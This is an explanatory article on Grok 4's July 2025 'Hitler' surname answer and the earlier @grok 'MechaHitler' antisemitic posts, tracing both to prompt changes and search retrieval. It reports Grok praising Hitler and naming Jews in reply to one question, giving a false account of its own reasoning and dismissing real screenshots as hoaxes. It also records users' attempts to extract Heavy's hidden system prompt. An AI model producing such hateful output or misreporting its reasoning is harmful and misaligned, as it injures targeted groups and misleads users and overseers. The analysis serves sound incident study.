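# Grok 4 and the "MechaHitler" surname of July 2025: what it answered, why, and how xAI fixed it

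## The events of 8 to 15 July 2025

In July 2025 Grok 4, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI, answered "Hitler" when users asked for its surname. xAI acknowledged the fault on 15 July, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The company said that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet for one, and its searches "picked up a viral meme" in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

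The meme dated from 8 July, the day before xAI launched Grok 4, when an automated Grok account on the social network X published a run of antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler" in some of them. An older model wrote those posts, and xAI gave a different cause for them than for Grok 4's surname answers. Some of the press conflated the two incidents. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, for example, described the latest Grok model as having named itself "MechaHitler" in reply to a user. That name came from the 8 July posts, whereas users reported that Grok 4 gave its surname as "Hitler".

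### How Grok produces an answer

Grok is a family of AI models and the products that xAI builds on them. The first version appeared in November 2023. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes it as Musk's alternative to chatbots that he considers left-leaning. Each version is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what should come next, one fragment at a time. Before release, the developer sets the model's internal parameters by training it on a very large body of text, the *training data*. The parameters then stay fixed, so they don't reflect later events unless the developer trains the model again.

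A released model's answers also depend on the text in the conversation. That text includes the *system prompt*, instructions that the developer places before the user's message in every conversation and that users usually do not see. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how an AI system responds. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. The company then said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

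Some models can also fetch text with a *search tool*, a function they can call during a conversation. The model writes a query, other software runs it on the web or on X, and the results are added to the conversation for the model to read. Bringing in outside text this way is called *retrieval*, and it does not change the model's parameters. A developer can stop a model from searching in an afternoon, while correcting an association in the parameters may require new training. Posts that appeared one day before a model's launch can hardly have shaped its training, but a search tool could find them immediately.

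Grok 4 works through a question in text before it answers, and the app shows users an account of its searches and thinking, called the *reasoning trace*. The trace may be incomplete, but it is better evidence of why the chatbot did something than the explanation it gives when asked afterwards. In *No, Grok, No*, a commentary of 9 July 2025, the blogger thezvi warned against relying on a model's statements about itself, since the model does not have the information.

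The @grok account is a separate product from the private Grok chat. X users tag it in a post, often with a question such as "is this real?", and it replies publicly. According to thezvi, its replies differ a good deal from those in the private chat, and in the reports available on 9 July, that week's trouble occurred only in the public account.

### The 8 July posts

On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote on X that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. That weekend, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added an instruction to the system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. On Tuesday 8 July, @grok praised Hitler, repeated stereotypes about Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a robotic Hitler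 in the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D, according to NDTV's *What Is MechaHitler?* (2025). Several of the posts focused on the name of an X account, "Steinberg", and treated Jewish surnames as a sign of political extremism. Press reports about Grok therefore already contained both "Hitler" and "surname" some days before users asked Grok 4 for its surname.

It is hard to tell from screenshots how much of this users provoked. thezvi pointed out that people had selected the worst examples, and that a message to Grok could contain invisible instructions that a screenshot would not show. In the best-known exchange, a user seems to have pressed the bot to choose between two names, so thezvi considered it a bit of a stretch, "but only a bit", to describe Grok as "proclaiming itself MechaHitler". Musk similarly called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" on 9 July. However, Engadget's *Grok team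 apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) noted that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

By Tuesday afternoon the bot had stopped giving text answers in public. xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day and began removing posts. The name continued to circulate, and Know Your Meme, a website that catalogues internet jokes, has a "MechaHitler" entry on the jokes about Grok's description of itself.

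xAI's apology followed in a thread on the Grok account, which Engadget dates to late on Friday 11 July and Willison to 12 July. The company wrote that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it had updated a code path "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that does its work before the language model writes a reply. The update brought back a set of deprecated instructions, that is, old ones no longer meant for use. They were active for 16 hours, which puts the end at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July and agrees with the reports that text answers stopped that afternoon.

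xAI wrote that its staff looked for the lines responsible by running ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time and observe what changes. They identified three instructions to the bot: to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect it, to reply like a human and be engaging, and not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. In a thread that already contained hateful posts, these instructions led @grok to match those posts. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the surrounding system.

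xAI's account is specific and plausible, but outsiders had little way to check it. In the passages that Engadget and Willison quote, xAI describes the effect of each line but gives no measurements. Willison also noticed that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of Grok's published system prompts. The line may predate that history, but its absence suggests that the published files did not include every instruction given to @grok.

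xAI's apology was in some tension with a post by Musk. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the apology thread as describing the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes Musk's post of 12 July, in which he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying model that training produces. The two statements are compatible if the old instructions set off a tendency that training had left in place. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, gave NPR a similar explanation. He said that chatbot models first learn from unfiltered online text, and that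 the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce the toxic part. If so, xAI's apology explains what triggered the behaviour but not why the model was so easily set off.

### The launch of Grok 4

The quoted parts of the apology do not name the model behind @grok on 8 July, but press reports identify it as Grok 3. CBS News reported that Grok 4 was released a day after Grok 3 made the antisemitic remarks. Scientific American also attributes the praise for Hitler to Grok 3, "the previous model", and Czopek agrees. Writing hours before the launch, thezvi treated the posts as distinct from Grok 4. If xAI's explanation of the surname answer is right, Grok 4 read about its predecessor and applied the description to itself.

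Musk presented Grok 4 on the night of Wednesday 9 July and claimed that it was smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline at once. Some accounts give Thursday as the release date, but xAI's technical name for the model, `grok-4-0709`, contains the earlier date. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, xAI trained Grok 4 to use certain tools, which it had not done with Grok 3, and its features included web search. The tool training is the change most relevant to the surname answer.

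xAI sold the model in two versions. The ordinary Grok 4 cost $30 a month. Grok 4 Heavy, at $300 a month, starts several agents, which are copies of the model working on the same question independently and in parallel. The agents then compare their findings and settle on an answer; Musk described this as "comparing notes" and said that it was not a majority vote. xAI had at that point published no model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. It had also not disclosed the training datasets or the date at which they end. Anyone outside the company who wanted to explain a strange answer had to work from the answer itself, the reasoning trace and the published prompts.

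Max Read reports in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that users discovered on the night of Thursday 10 July that Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before taking sides on contested political questions. By Sunday 13 July users were sharing the surname answer. TechIssuesToday (2025) collected examples from Grok 4 Heavy, so Heavy's comparison between agents had not caught the fault. On 15 July xAI issued a statement that addressed both faults and announced changes to the prompts.

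| Date (2025) | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces a "significantly" improved @grok; xAI changes the system prompt over the weekend | Michigan Public |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific | By xAI's account, an upstream update restores old instructions to @grok | Engadget |
| 8 July | @grok publishes the antisemitic posts and calls itself "MechaHitler"; its text replies stop in the afternoon | Michigan Public |
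| 9 July | xAI launches Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy | Czopek |
| 10 to 11 July | Users report that Grok 4 searches for Musk's views before answering | Read |
| 12 July (late on 11 July in some accounts) | xAI apologises for the 8 July posts | Willison |
| 13 July | Users report that Grok 4 Heavy gives its surname as "Hitler" | TechIssuesToday |
| 15 July | xAI explains the surname answer and announces new prompt lines | Willison |

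### The company and the model since then

The company was called xAI throughout these events and has changed its name twice since. On 2 February 2026, Musk announced that his rocket company SpaceX had acquired it (Berg, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, 2026). It became SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026 (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). On 4 October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). The company's X account now carries the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, based on a screenshot described in The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*.

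Grok 4 is discontinued. On 15 May 2026, xAI withdrew `grok-4-0709` and Grok 3 from its API, the interface other software uses to call its models. Oracle, which had offered Grok 4 through its own cloud service, set 15 August 2026 as the end of access, according to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*. The old model name still works in xAI's API, but according to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests to it go to a newer model, Grok 4.3, at a low reasoning effort setting. Anyone who puts the surname question to `grok-4-0709` today will therefore get Grok 4.3's answer, so evidence about Grok 4 has to come from records made while it was running.

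## Establishing what Grok 4 answered

Repairing a faulty answer requires knowing exactly what the model answered, to which question and in which product. Press accounts of the surname answer differ on all three points. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* attributes the answer to the public Grok account on X, MediaPost gives the name as "MechaHitler", and xAI's own statement quotes a different question from the one in the best-documented test.

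### Riley Goodside's test

Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer (someone who studies how the wording of a request affects a model's output), ran that test. On 13 July 2025 he posted on X that Grok 4 Heavy "returns its surname and no other text", and attached an image of the reply, "Hitler". In a second post he shared a screen recording of his Grok history, which he said showed the same reply in five separate chats in a row. TechIssuesToday reproduced the text of both posts and gives his prompt as "return your surname and no other text".

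Some X users disputed the result in a Community Note, a comment that users write and attach to someone else's post. According to a reader on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the note suggested that an earlier prompt had set Grok up to give this exact answer. Other readers in the discussion, a copy of which survives on the site frontpage, replied that the note was wrong and linked to Goodside's own posts on the matter.

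The suspicion was reasonable, because a user can tell a chatbot to call itself Hitler, ask for its surname in the next message and crop the screenshot to show only the second exchange. The recording makes this explanation less likely. A model ordinarily has access only to the current conversation, so Goodside would have had to plant the instruction in all five chats. xAI removed most of the remaining doubt on 15 July, when it acknowledged that a question about Grok 4's surname led to "undesirable results", in a statement that Willison reproduced. The company could check its own systems and had good reason to say so if users had faked the answer.

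The statement, however, gives the question as "What is your surname?", and the difference in wording may matter. That question lets a model explain that it has no surname. Goodside's prompt asks for a surname and nothing else, which pushes the model towards producing a name, although it could still reply "none". The reply also lacks any context that might show where the name came from. Grok 4 had already given an offensive answer to a similarly restrictive prompt. The Intercept (2025) reported that when a user asked on 9 July for a one-word answer on which group was primarily responsible for mass migration to the West, the model replied "Jews". Goodside's five chats are therefore good evidence about his own prompt but a poor guide to how often the plainer question produced "Hitler".

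### Answers from other users

TechIssuesToday reported that many other Heavy users confirmed Goodside's result, and linked to three of their posts. X user Simon Smith wrote on 13 July that people had replicated it "repeatedly", but gave no count. Some users also got "Hitler" from the standard Grok 4, so the fault did not depend on the way Heavy compares the work of several agents. Emad Mostaque, founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, posted a screenshot in which Heavy gave its first name as "Adolf".

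Other users got different answers. TechIssuesToday lists "Smith", "4" and "none" among them, but does not state how many people received each one, which version of Grok they used or how they phrased the question. "None" is correct, given that xAI says the model has no surname. "4" makes sense if "Grok 4" is read as a first name and a last name. "Smith" is a very common English surname and could be a placeholder.

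These exceptions show that the answer was not universal, but they are not enough to estimate how often Grok 4 gave it. People who saw "Hitler" had much more reason to post it than people who saw "none", so the answers that reached the press probably overstate how common it was. The exceptions are also compatible with Goodside's unbroken run, because users may have had different settings, asked at different times or received different search results.

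Replications after Goodside's post are also weaker evidence, because Grok 4 could search X, where posts about its surname were multiplying. One user shared a screenshot of a reasoning trace that mentioned recent posts about Grok 4 Heavy replying "Hitler". From then on, a new "Hitler" reply might only repeat reports of earlier ones, so it does not independently confirm the original fault.

The time of each chat therefore matters, but for most of the replications nobody published it. Goodside's first post can be dated because X encodes the time of publication in every post's ID. The ID preserved in the Hacker News thread corresponds to 05:23 UTC on 13 July, which was late evening on 12 July in California. His chats took place before then, but it is not known how long before.

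TechIssuesToday also found "a couple" of X posts with screenshots in which other companies' chatbots, and an earlier version of Grok, appeared to give the same surname. These screenshots are too weak to support any conclusion about other models. They would suggest that the problem extended beyond Grok 4 only if the replies were genuine and unprompted, and the article does not name the other chatbots, give their prompts, or report any attempt to repeat the result. Even if the screenshots are genuine, another chatbot with a search tool might have found the same news about Grok.

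### "Hitler" and "MechaHitler"

Goodside and other users documented Grok 4 giving its surname as "Hitler", without the "Mecha" prefix that @grok had used on 8 July. There appears to be no record of Grok 4 giving "MechaHitler" as its surname. No such reply appears in the posts that TechIssuesToday collected or in the Hacker News discussion, where the closest thing is a reader's joke that the first name was presumably "Mecha".

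The two names were easily confused because xAI's statement quotes the question about the surname and then the word "MechaHitler", but the passage that the press reproduced does not include Grok 4's reply. A reader who had not seen Goodside's post would naturally take "MechaHitler" to be the answer. The 8 July posts may have added to the confusion, because they also contain the name without the prefix. Michigan Public reported that when a user asked @grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with Jewish people, it replied "Adolf Hitler, no question". There the bot was recommending Hitler, whereas five days later Grok 4 gave the name as its own.

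Grok 4 gave its surname as "Hitler", so an explanation that accounts only for how the model found the word "MechaHitler" is incomplete. If Grok 4 took the surname from the "MechaHitler" meme, either it dropped the prefix, perhaps because "Hitler" is the part that is a real surname, or it read other text that already used the shorter form. TechIssuesToday mentions speculation that people had been jokingly calling the chatbot "Grok Hitler". Mostaque's "Adolf" is also easier to connect with the historical person than with the video-game character.

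The same distinction matters when searching stored conversations for further cases. A search for "MechaHitler" would miss the reply users received, while a case-insensitive search for "Hitler" would find both that reply and "MechaHitler".

### What five out of five can establish

*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* states that Grok 4 "consistently" replied "Hitler" and mentions no exceptions. Five identical replies in five attempts suggest a high rate of that answer.

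Let p be the probability that a single chat returns "Hitler". If the chats are independent of one another, the probability that all five do so is p multiplied by itself five times, or p^5. The usual lower limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which this result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

p^5 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

If the true rate were below about 55%, a run of five matching answers would occur less than one time in twenty. This calculation is one-sided, so it sets only a minimum. The true rate could be as high as 100%, since no chat in the run gave another answer.

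If Grok 4 answered "Hitler" 50% of the time, the chance of getting that answer five times out of five would be about 3%. The chance would be about 33% at a true rate of 80%, and about 59% at 90%. Goodside's test is therefore reasonable evidence that "Hitler" was the usual reply under his conditions, but it cannot distinguish a model that always gives this answer from one that gives it four times in five. He would have needed 29 "Hitler" replies in a row to raise the lower limit to 90%.

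The figure applies only to his prompt, on his account, on that day, and only if he reported every attempt. If he ran more chats and showed the most striking five, the true rate could be lower. His phrase "in a row" implies that he left nothing out between the first and the fifth, but he could have run others before or after them.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. It requires that the outcome of one chat gives no information about the next beyond what the overall rate already gives, and there are several ways in which this could fail:

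- **Search results.** Five searches within a few minutes are likely to return many of the same pages. If one prominent post led the model to "Hitler", it could do so in every chat, and an hour later a different set of posts might have led to a different answer.
- **Account memory.** Some chatbots carry information from earlier chats into new ones. If this feature was active, the first reply could have influenced the other four.
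- **Custom instructions.** Many chat products let users save instructions that apply to every conversation. An instruction about the chatbot's name or personality would affect all five chats in the same way, and opening a new chat would not remove it.

This kind of dependence weakens the result considerably. If the five chats shared everything that mattered, they count as one observation, and the same formula gives a lower limit of only 5%. If they carry as much information as two independent chats, the limit is about 22%. The real limit is probably between 5% and 55%, but the information published with the test is not enough to calculate it. Heavy's use of several agents does not increase the number of observations, because each chat still yields only one reply.

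The replications partly make up for this. Other people's accounts would not share Goodside's memory or custom instructions, so their "Hitler" replies make it very unlikely that his settings were responsible. The replies could still reflect shared search results, because everyone asked within the same few days and the model searched the same internet. If xAI's explanation is right, those results caused the fault, and Grok gave the same answer across chats because it drew on the same posts.

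### The quality of the evidence

Goodside's recording is the strongest public evidence of the reply. It is harder to fake than a still image because it covers several chats, comes from a named person and shows the app in use. But it records only what appeared on the screen, so it cannot show everything that xAI's software sent to the model.

Shared chats are of similar value. Grok lets users create a link to a stored conversation that others can open on xAI's site. A Hacker News reader pointed to an earlier thread with such links and noted that they involved no previous prompts or altered text. This addresses the main objection to screenshots, that anyone can edit the words on a web page with the browser's built-in tools before taking one. A screenshot can also leave out earlier parts of a conversation. Screenshots from several unconnected users are more convincing than one, but some of those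 users may have been joining in a joke. Another reader, in the discussion on frontpage, declined to trust anything posted about the incident because some people were inventing replies or taking them out of context.

Second-hand reports are the weakest evidence, and their accuracy varies. Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) correctly names Grok 4 Heavy and prints Goodside's post alongside xAI's statement, so readers can compare the two. BusinessGhana reports that the surname answer and the antisemitic posts both appeared on the X account after Grok 4 launched, but @grok had published the antisemitic posts the day before the launch. Goodside's recording shows his own chat history, which suggests that the surname answer came from the private product rather than @grok.

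Grok's statements about its own answer deserve even less weight. In one shared chat, a user asked how it had arrived at the name. Grok replied that it had no personal surname, had considered the "playful or provocative nature" of the request and had made "a deliberate choice" of a historical figure. It did not mention a search. Another reader objected that Grok had dismissed genuine screenshots of its own posts as hoaxes the previous week. The shared chat is useful evidence that Grok gave the answer, but poor evidence of why it did.

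None of these sources provides as full a log as an engineer would want. The table compares the main items such a log would include with what is publicly known about Goodside's test.

| Item in a proper log | What is known about Goodside's test |
|---|---|
| Product and exact model version | Grok 4 Heavy; no version number |
| Time of each chat | Before 05:23 UTC on 13 July |
| User's message | "return your surname and no other text", as TechIssuesToday gives it |
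| System prompt | No copy from the chats themselves |
| Memory and custom instructions | No published record of the settings |
| Search queries and results | No complete record; other users posted fragments |
| All attempts, including other answers | Five shown; any others unknown |

Goodside could not easily have obtained the system prompt. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, relayed an anonymous user's report that Heavy, unlike the standard Grok 4, had measures to keep its instructions private. When the user asked to see them, Heavy replied after 98.54 seconds that it could not show them. At other times it began to print parts of the prompt before a separate mechanism stopped it. xAI published prompt files for Grok 4, but a Heavy user could not directly confirm that Heavy was using the same text.

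The search results are even harder to recover than the system prompt. The prompt is a fixed document that xAI could release later, but a search of X returns different posts from one hour to the next, and by the afternoon of 13 July many of the newest posts were about the surname answer itself. Outside xAI, the only record of what Grok 4 read before it replied is in the reasoning traces that users opened and saved.

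## Following the answer back to the search results

According to xAI, Grok 4 searched for a surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Copies of the system prompt, descriptions of the search tools and a few saved reasoning traces support much of this account. The main gap in the evidence is that no complete trace appears to be public for Goodside's five chats, which produced the first answers.

### A name without a surname

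Grok 4's system prompt opened with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI". Willison had the model repeat the prompt and saved a copy on 11 July under his GitHub username, simonw (2025). The copy covers subscriptions, apps, searching and formatting, but gives no surname and no guidance on questions about the model itself.

Goodside's prompt presupposes that a surname exists, so unless Grok 4 rejected that assumption, it had to make up a name or search for one. Several lines in the system prompt favoured searching. One described Grok's knowledge as "continuously updated", which can only be true of a model with fixed parameters if it searches. Another encouraged "deeper and wider searches" of X. For controversial questions, the system prompt included a warning about biased views in the media but no such warning about X users. None of these lines mentions names, so their effect on the surname question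 is an inference.

Grok 4's training also encouraged it to search. xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4* (9 July 2025), says the company trained the model to use tools through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. It also says that Grok 4 chooses its own search queries, so the model could search without a user asking it to.

Traces from another kind of question show this process. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer to whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The trace noted that Grok had no personal opinions. The model then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts, received 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel". In another user's screenshot, Grok 4 looked for posts by @grok instead. It found no recent ones on the subject, searched the web for Grok's past statements, and answered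 "Palestine".

In both chats, the model lacked a fact about itself and looked for it in public statements by Grok or its owner. A surname would be the same kind of fact.

### The search tools and their ranking

Willison's copy of the system prompt leaves out the tool specifications. About five hours later, simonw (2025) saved Grok's own description of its web search tool, which takes a query and the number of results to return. A fuller copy of the prompt lists the other tools, but it also contains the identity instruction that xAI added after the surname answer, so some details may differ from what Grok 4 used on 12 and 13 July. The differences are probably small, since a sample trace in xAI's launch announcement already shows the model filtering X posts by date and number of likes.

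| Tool | What it returns | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Web pages that match a query | 10 results (maximum 30) |
| Web search with snippets | Long extracts from the matching pages | None listed |
| Browse page | A summary of one web page, written by a language model | None listed |
| X keyword search | Posts that contain particular words, with optional filters | 10 posts, sorted by "Top" |
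| X semantic search | Posts close in meaning to the query | 10 posts above a minimum relevance score |
| X thread fetch | A post together with the posts around it | None listed |

The default "Top" order matters most for the surname answer. X's *Search result FAQs* explains that a post's place in "Top" depends on its popularity, the keywords it contains and many other factors. X's *Search Recommendations* gives the formula:

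score = 1 × engagement + 0.5 × health + 0.031 × relevance

The engagement score reflects how much users interact with a post, and likes, replies, reposts and quotes count most towards it. Spam reports, blocks and rule violations affect the health score. The relevance score includes how well the post matches the query, and it has by far the smallest weight.

If each score ran from 0 to 1, a viral joke with 0.9 for engagement, 0.6 for health and 0.5 for relevance would total 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.0155, or about 1.22. A little-read post that answers the question exactly might have 0.1 for engagement and 1 for both health and relevance, for a total of 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.031, or about 0.63. It would appear well below the joke. X does not publish the range of each score, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

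The words of the query still matter, because they largely determine which posts are among the roughly 500 candidates that X's system collects first. The system then ranks those posts and keeps 50, and popularity has the most influence on their order. A model that reads only the first ten will mostly see posts that were widely shared.

X wrote this description for people who use its search page, where results also depend on a user's location and interests. The shared label "Top" suggests that Grok's tool used the same ranking, but no public document confirms it. Grok 4 could also favour popular posts through its own queries. In xAI's sample trace, a user asks for a popular post about a word puzzle, and the model restricts some searches to posts with at least 100 likes and one to posts with at least 500. Those limits suited that request, but Grok 4 might not have set them for a question about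 its name.

Posts about "MechaHitler" were popular enough to do well under such a ranking. Know Your Meme's *MechaHitler (Grok)* records one joke about Musk having "made MechaHitler" that got over 11,000 likes in a day, and a screenshot of Grok introducing itself by that name that got over 25,000. Both came from other users' accounts, so they did not disappear when xAI deleted @grok's posts. The jokes were four days old by 12 July, recent enough for the separate index X keeps of posts from the last 7 to 10 days.

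### An illustrative search

In the following hypothetical example, Grok 4 receives Goodside's prompt on the evening of 12 July in California, before anyone has posted about the surname answer.

The model finds "Grok 4" in its system prompt but no surname, and decides to search. It sends `Grok AI surname` to the web search tool and `Grok (surname OR "last name")` to X keyword search. It then tries X semantic search with "what is Grok's full name", which can also find posts that contain neither "surname" nor "last name". The results might include the following:

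| Possible result | Why it matches | Name it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| News report on the 8 July posts | Mentions Grok, Jewish surnames and what the bot called itself | MechaHitler |
| Joke about the 8 July posts | Gives Grok a name | MechaHitler or Mecha-Hitler |
| Joke that calls the chatbot "Grok Hitler" | Puts a surname after "Grok" | Hitler |
| Page about the meaning of the word "grok" | Contains the word | None |

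The news report happens to match the search especially well because it mentions surnames, but they are not Grok's. A page stating that Grok has no surname would be more useful, but hardly anyone had a reason to write one before 13 July.

The model now has the name "MechaHitler" but still needs a surname, and only "Hitler" is one. Some users also separated the two parts with a hyphen. Know Your Meme lists a widely shared post with the line "Mecha-Hitler is worse than Hitler, imo", which includes both the hyphenated name and the surname alone.

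If the results included jokes about "Grok Hitler", the model could copy the last word. Both routes lead to the same reply, so the reply alone is not enough to tell which one Grok 4 took, or whether it took either.

### Retrieved text against a model's own knowledge

A person who read these results would recognise a joke, but Grok 4 apparently treated similar material as information about its name. Research on language models makes this less surprising. Researchers call it a *context-memory conflict* when the text in a conversation contradicts what a model learned in training. The results of experiments on such conflicts vary widely with how convincing the text is and how much of it the model receives.

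*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several studies of conflicts between a model's trained answers and the text it is given. Longpre and colleagues (2021) gave models a passage with the correct name replaced by another, and the models kept to their trained answer in 47% of cases. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that argued for a false answer, and the models followed the passage 96% of the time. When Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages, models gave memorised answers in fewer than 3.6% of cases. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference between the first two results to the quality of the evidence. Chen's result is closer to Grok 4's situation, since one search can return ten posts and the model can run several searches.

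Whether the task calls for outside text at all also matters. *Task Matters* (2025) separates tasks that a model should solve using a supplied passage from tasks it should solve using trained knowledge alone. Contradictory passages lowered performance even on the second kind, where they served as a distraction, although less plausible passages did less harm. For this kind of task, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model newer than Grok 4, was 89.2% accurate without a passage but only 33.7% accurate with a highly plausible one that contradicted its trained knowledge.

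The surname question resembles these tasks, because nothing on the web could tell Grok 4 more about its name than xAI already had. But the experiments test whether a model will abandon a correct answer, and Grok 4 had no surname. It might have learned in training that chatbots do not have surnames, but that would protect it less against a false answer than knowing a specific name. The published percentages may therefore understate how often a model adopts a retrieved answer when it has no specific answer of its own, though none of them comes from testing a model on its own name.

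ConflictBank, a much larger dataset, supports the same conclusion. *MillStone* (2025) reports that Su and colleagues (2024) built it from 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They found that models were highly receptive to outside evidence but preferred evidence that agreed with what they had learned. Claims that seemed reasonable and were close to a model's existing knowledge caused more confusion than plain factual errors. Larger models were also more susceptible than smaller ones from the same family, so greater capability alone does not protect against this fault.

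There is also no obvious place inside a model to correct it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues (2025) on attention heads, the components through which a language model relates one part of a text to another. Some heads give more weight to the supplied text and others to trained knowledge, but they can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly, so an engineer could not rely on adjusting a single head. It is more practical to change what the model searches for or how it should treat the results.

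### The effect of "no other text"

Goodside's wording affected the last step, in which the model turns its search results into a reply. Because he told Grok 4 to return a surname "and no other text", the reply didn't include where the name came from, any doubt about it, or any sign that it was a joke. Without that restriction, Grok 4 could have used the same results to write that it has no surname and that X users had nicknamed it after the 8 July posts, which would have caused little trouble.

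Grok 4 did not always follow such restrictions. Willison repeated his question about Israel and Palestine with "who should one support" in place of "who do you support", and again asked for a one-word answer. This time the model ran three web searches and two X searches, then wrote a long answer with a comparison table. The new question was about the conflict rather than about Grok, which may be why the model handled it differently. But Willison describes only one attempt with the new wording, and the same prompt can produce different results.

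To find out where the name came from, an engineer could repeat the question without the restriction and compare the two traces, because the longer reply might include its source.

### Reports of the answer as sources for the answer

The most direct trace evidence is the 13 July screenshot in which the model cites posts about its own answer. In the wording TechIssuesToday reproduced, recent X posts "show Grok 4 Heavy replying 'Hitler' when asked for its surname". The user who shared the screenshot concluded that flooding X with such posts "heavily influences the answer".

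Goodside had published his result earlier the same day. In less than 24 hours, posts about Grok 4's answer had become a source for that answer:

1. Grok 4 Heavy replies "Hitler".
2. Users post the reply on X, where it spreads quickly.
3. Another user asks the same question, and the model searches X.
4. The search returns posts about the earlier reply.
5. The model cites those posts and replies "Hitler", which gives users something new to post.

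Posts about the surname answer could make Grok more likely to repeat it. They matched the question far better than the jokes of 8 July because they contained "Grok", "surname" and "Hitler" in a single sentence. They were also newer and attracted a lot of attention. Even if the original jokes had dropped out of the search results, the model would still have found the name in these later posts.

The posts were also accurate, since Grok 4 Heavy had replied "Hitler". The model mistakenly treated these reports of what it had said as evidence of its name. Filtering out unreliable sources would not have prevented this, because a careful news article about the fault could have misled the model as easily as a joke.

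Simon Smith, an X user quoted by TechIssuesToday, connected the answer with "hyperstition", a term for a fiction that becomes real because people repeat it. The term fits the loop fairly well, but the loop needed only a search tool and a popular subject, not a change to the model's parameters.

The trace cannot show where the first "Hitler" answer came from. Posts about the surname answer did not exist until Grok 4 had given it at least once, so it must have had another source. The 8 July posts and the reaction to them are the obvious candidate, but training data is also possible. The trace also does not prove that posts about the surname answer determined the later reply, because the model might have answered "Hitler" without them.

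Evidence for a direct link to the 8 July posts is weaker. In the Hacker News discussion preserved on frontpage, a reader wrote that replies below Goodside's post showed the model googling itself and finding news articles about the "MechaHitler" incident. This agrees with xAI's account, but the reader did not identify the chat or say when it took place. The main source for the link is xAI's statement of 15 July. The company could presumably check its records of the searches, but the statement, as Willison reproduced it, includes no query, search result or trace.

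### What Grok 4 Heavy may have added

xAI presented Heavy as a way for Grok to "consider multiple hypotheses at once", and the mock-up in its announcement shows three agents at work. Comparing several attempts can catch an error that only one agent makes. It is much less useful when all of them search the same sites with similar queries and read the same posts.

A simple calculation shows how comparison can even make a common error more frequent. Suppose that three agents work independently, that each has a probability p of arriving at "Hitler", and that Heavy returns the majority answer. The probability that at least two of them agree on "Hitler" is:

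3p²(1 − p) + p³

If a single agent replies "Hitler" 80% of the time, Heavy would do so about 90% of the time, but if the single-agent rate is 30%, Heavy's would fall to about 22%. Heavy would therefore strengthen whichever tendency the single agents already had. If the agents shared all their search results and always reached the same conclusion, comparing their answers would not change the rate.

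Musk denied that Heavy takes a majority vote, so the real procedure must differ from this calculation. If the agents compare notes, as he put it, one that found posts about "Grok Hitler" may seem better informed than one that found nothing and proposes "none". More agents also run more searches, which makes it more likely that one of them finds the meme. Both effects are plausible, but nobody outside xAI could measure them.

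Even Heavy's instructions were uncertain. When Heavy refused to show its system prompt, Willison first thought this was deliberate, but he later added other explanations, including that the app may have failed to display the prompt because parts of it contained markup tags. One user asked Heavy to replace the tag brackets with underscores and, after about five minutes, received a text whose opening calls the model "a curious AI", unlike the opening of the standard Grok 4 prompt.

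Willison also suggested that Heavy may have searched the web for a Grok system prompt and returned what it found. If so, Heavy answered a question about its own instructions the same way Grok 4 apparently answered the question about its surname. Willison concluded that Heavy's lack of transparency made it impossible to tell.

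## Testing xAI's explanation against the alternatives

In its statement of 15 July, xAI says that Grok 4 has no surname, that it therefore searches the internet when a user asks for one, and that its searches have led to "undesirable results", such as finding the meme in which "it called itself 'MechaHitler'".

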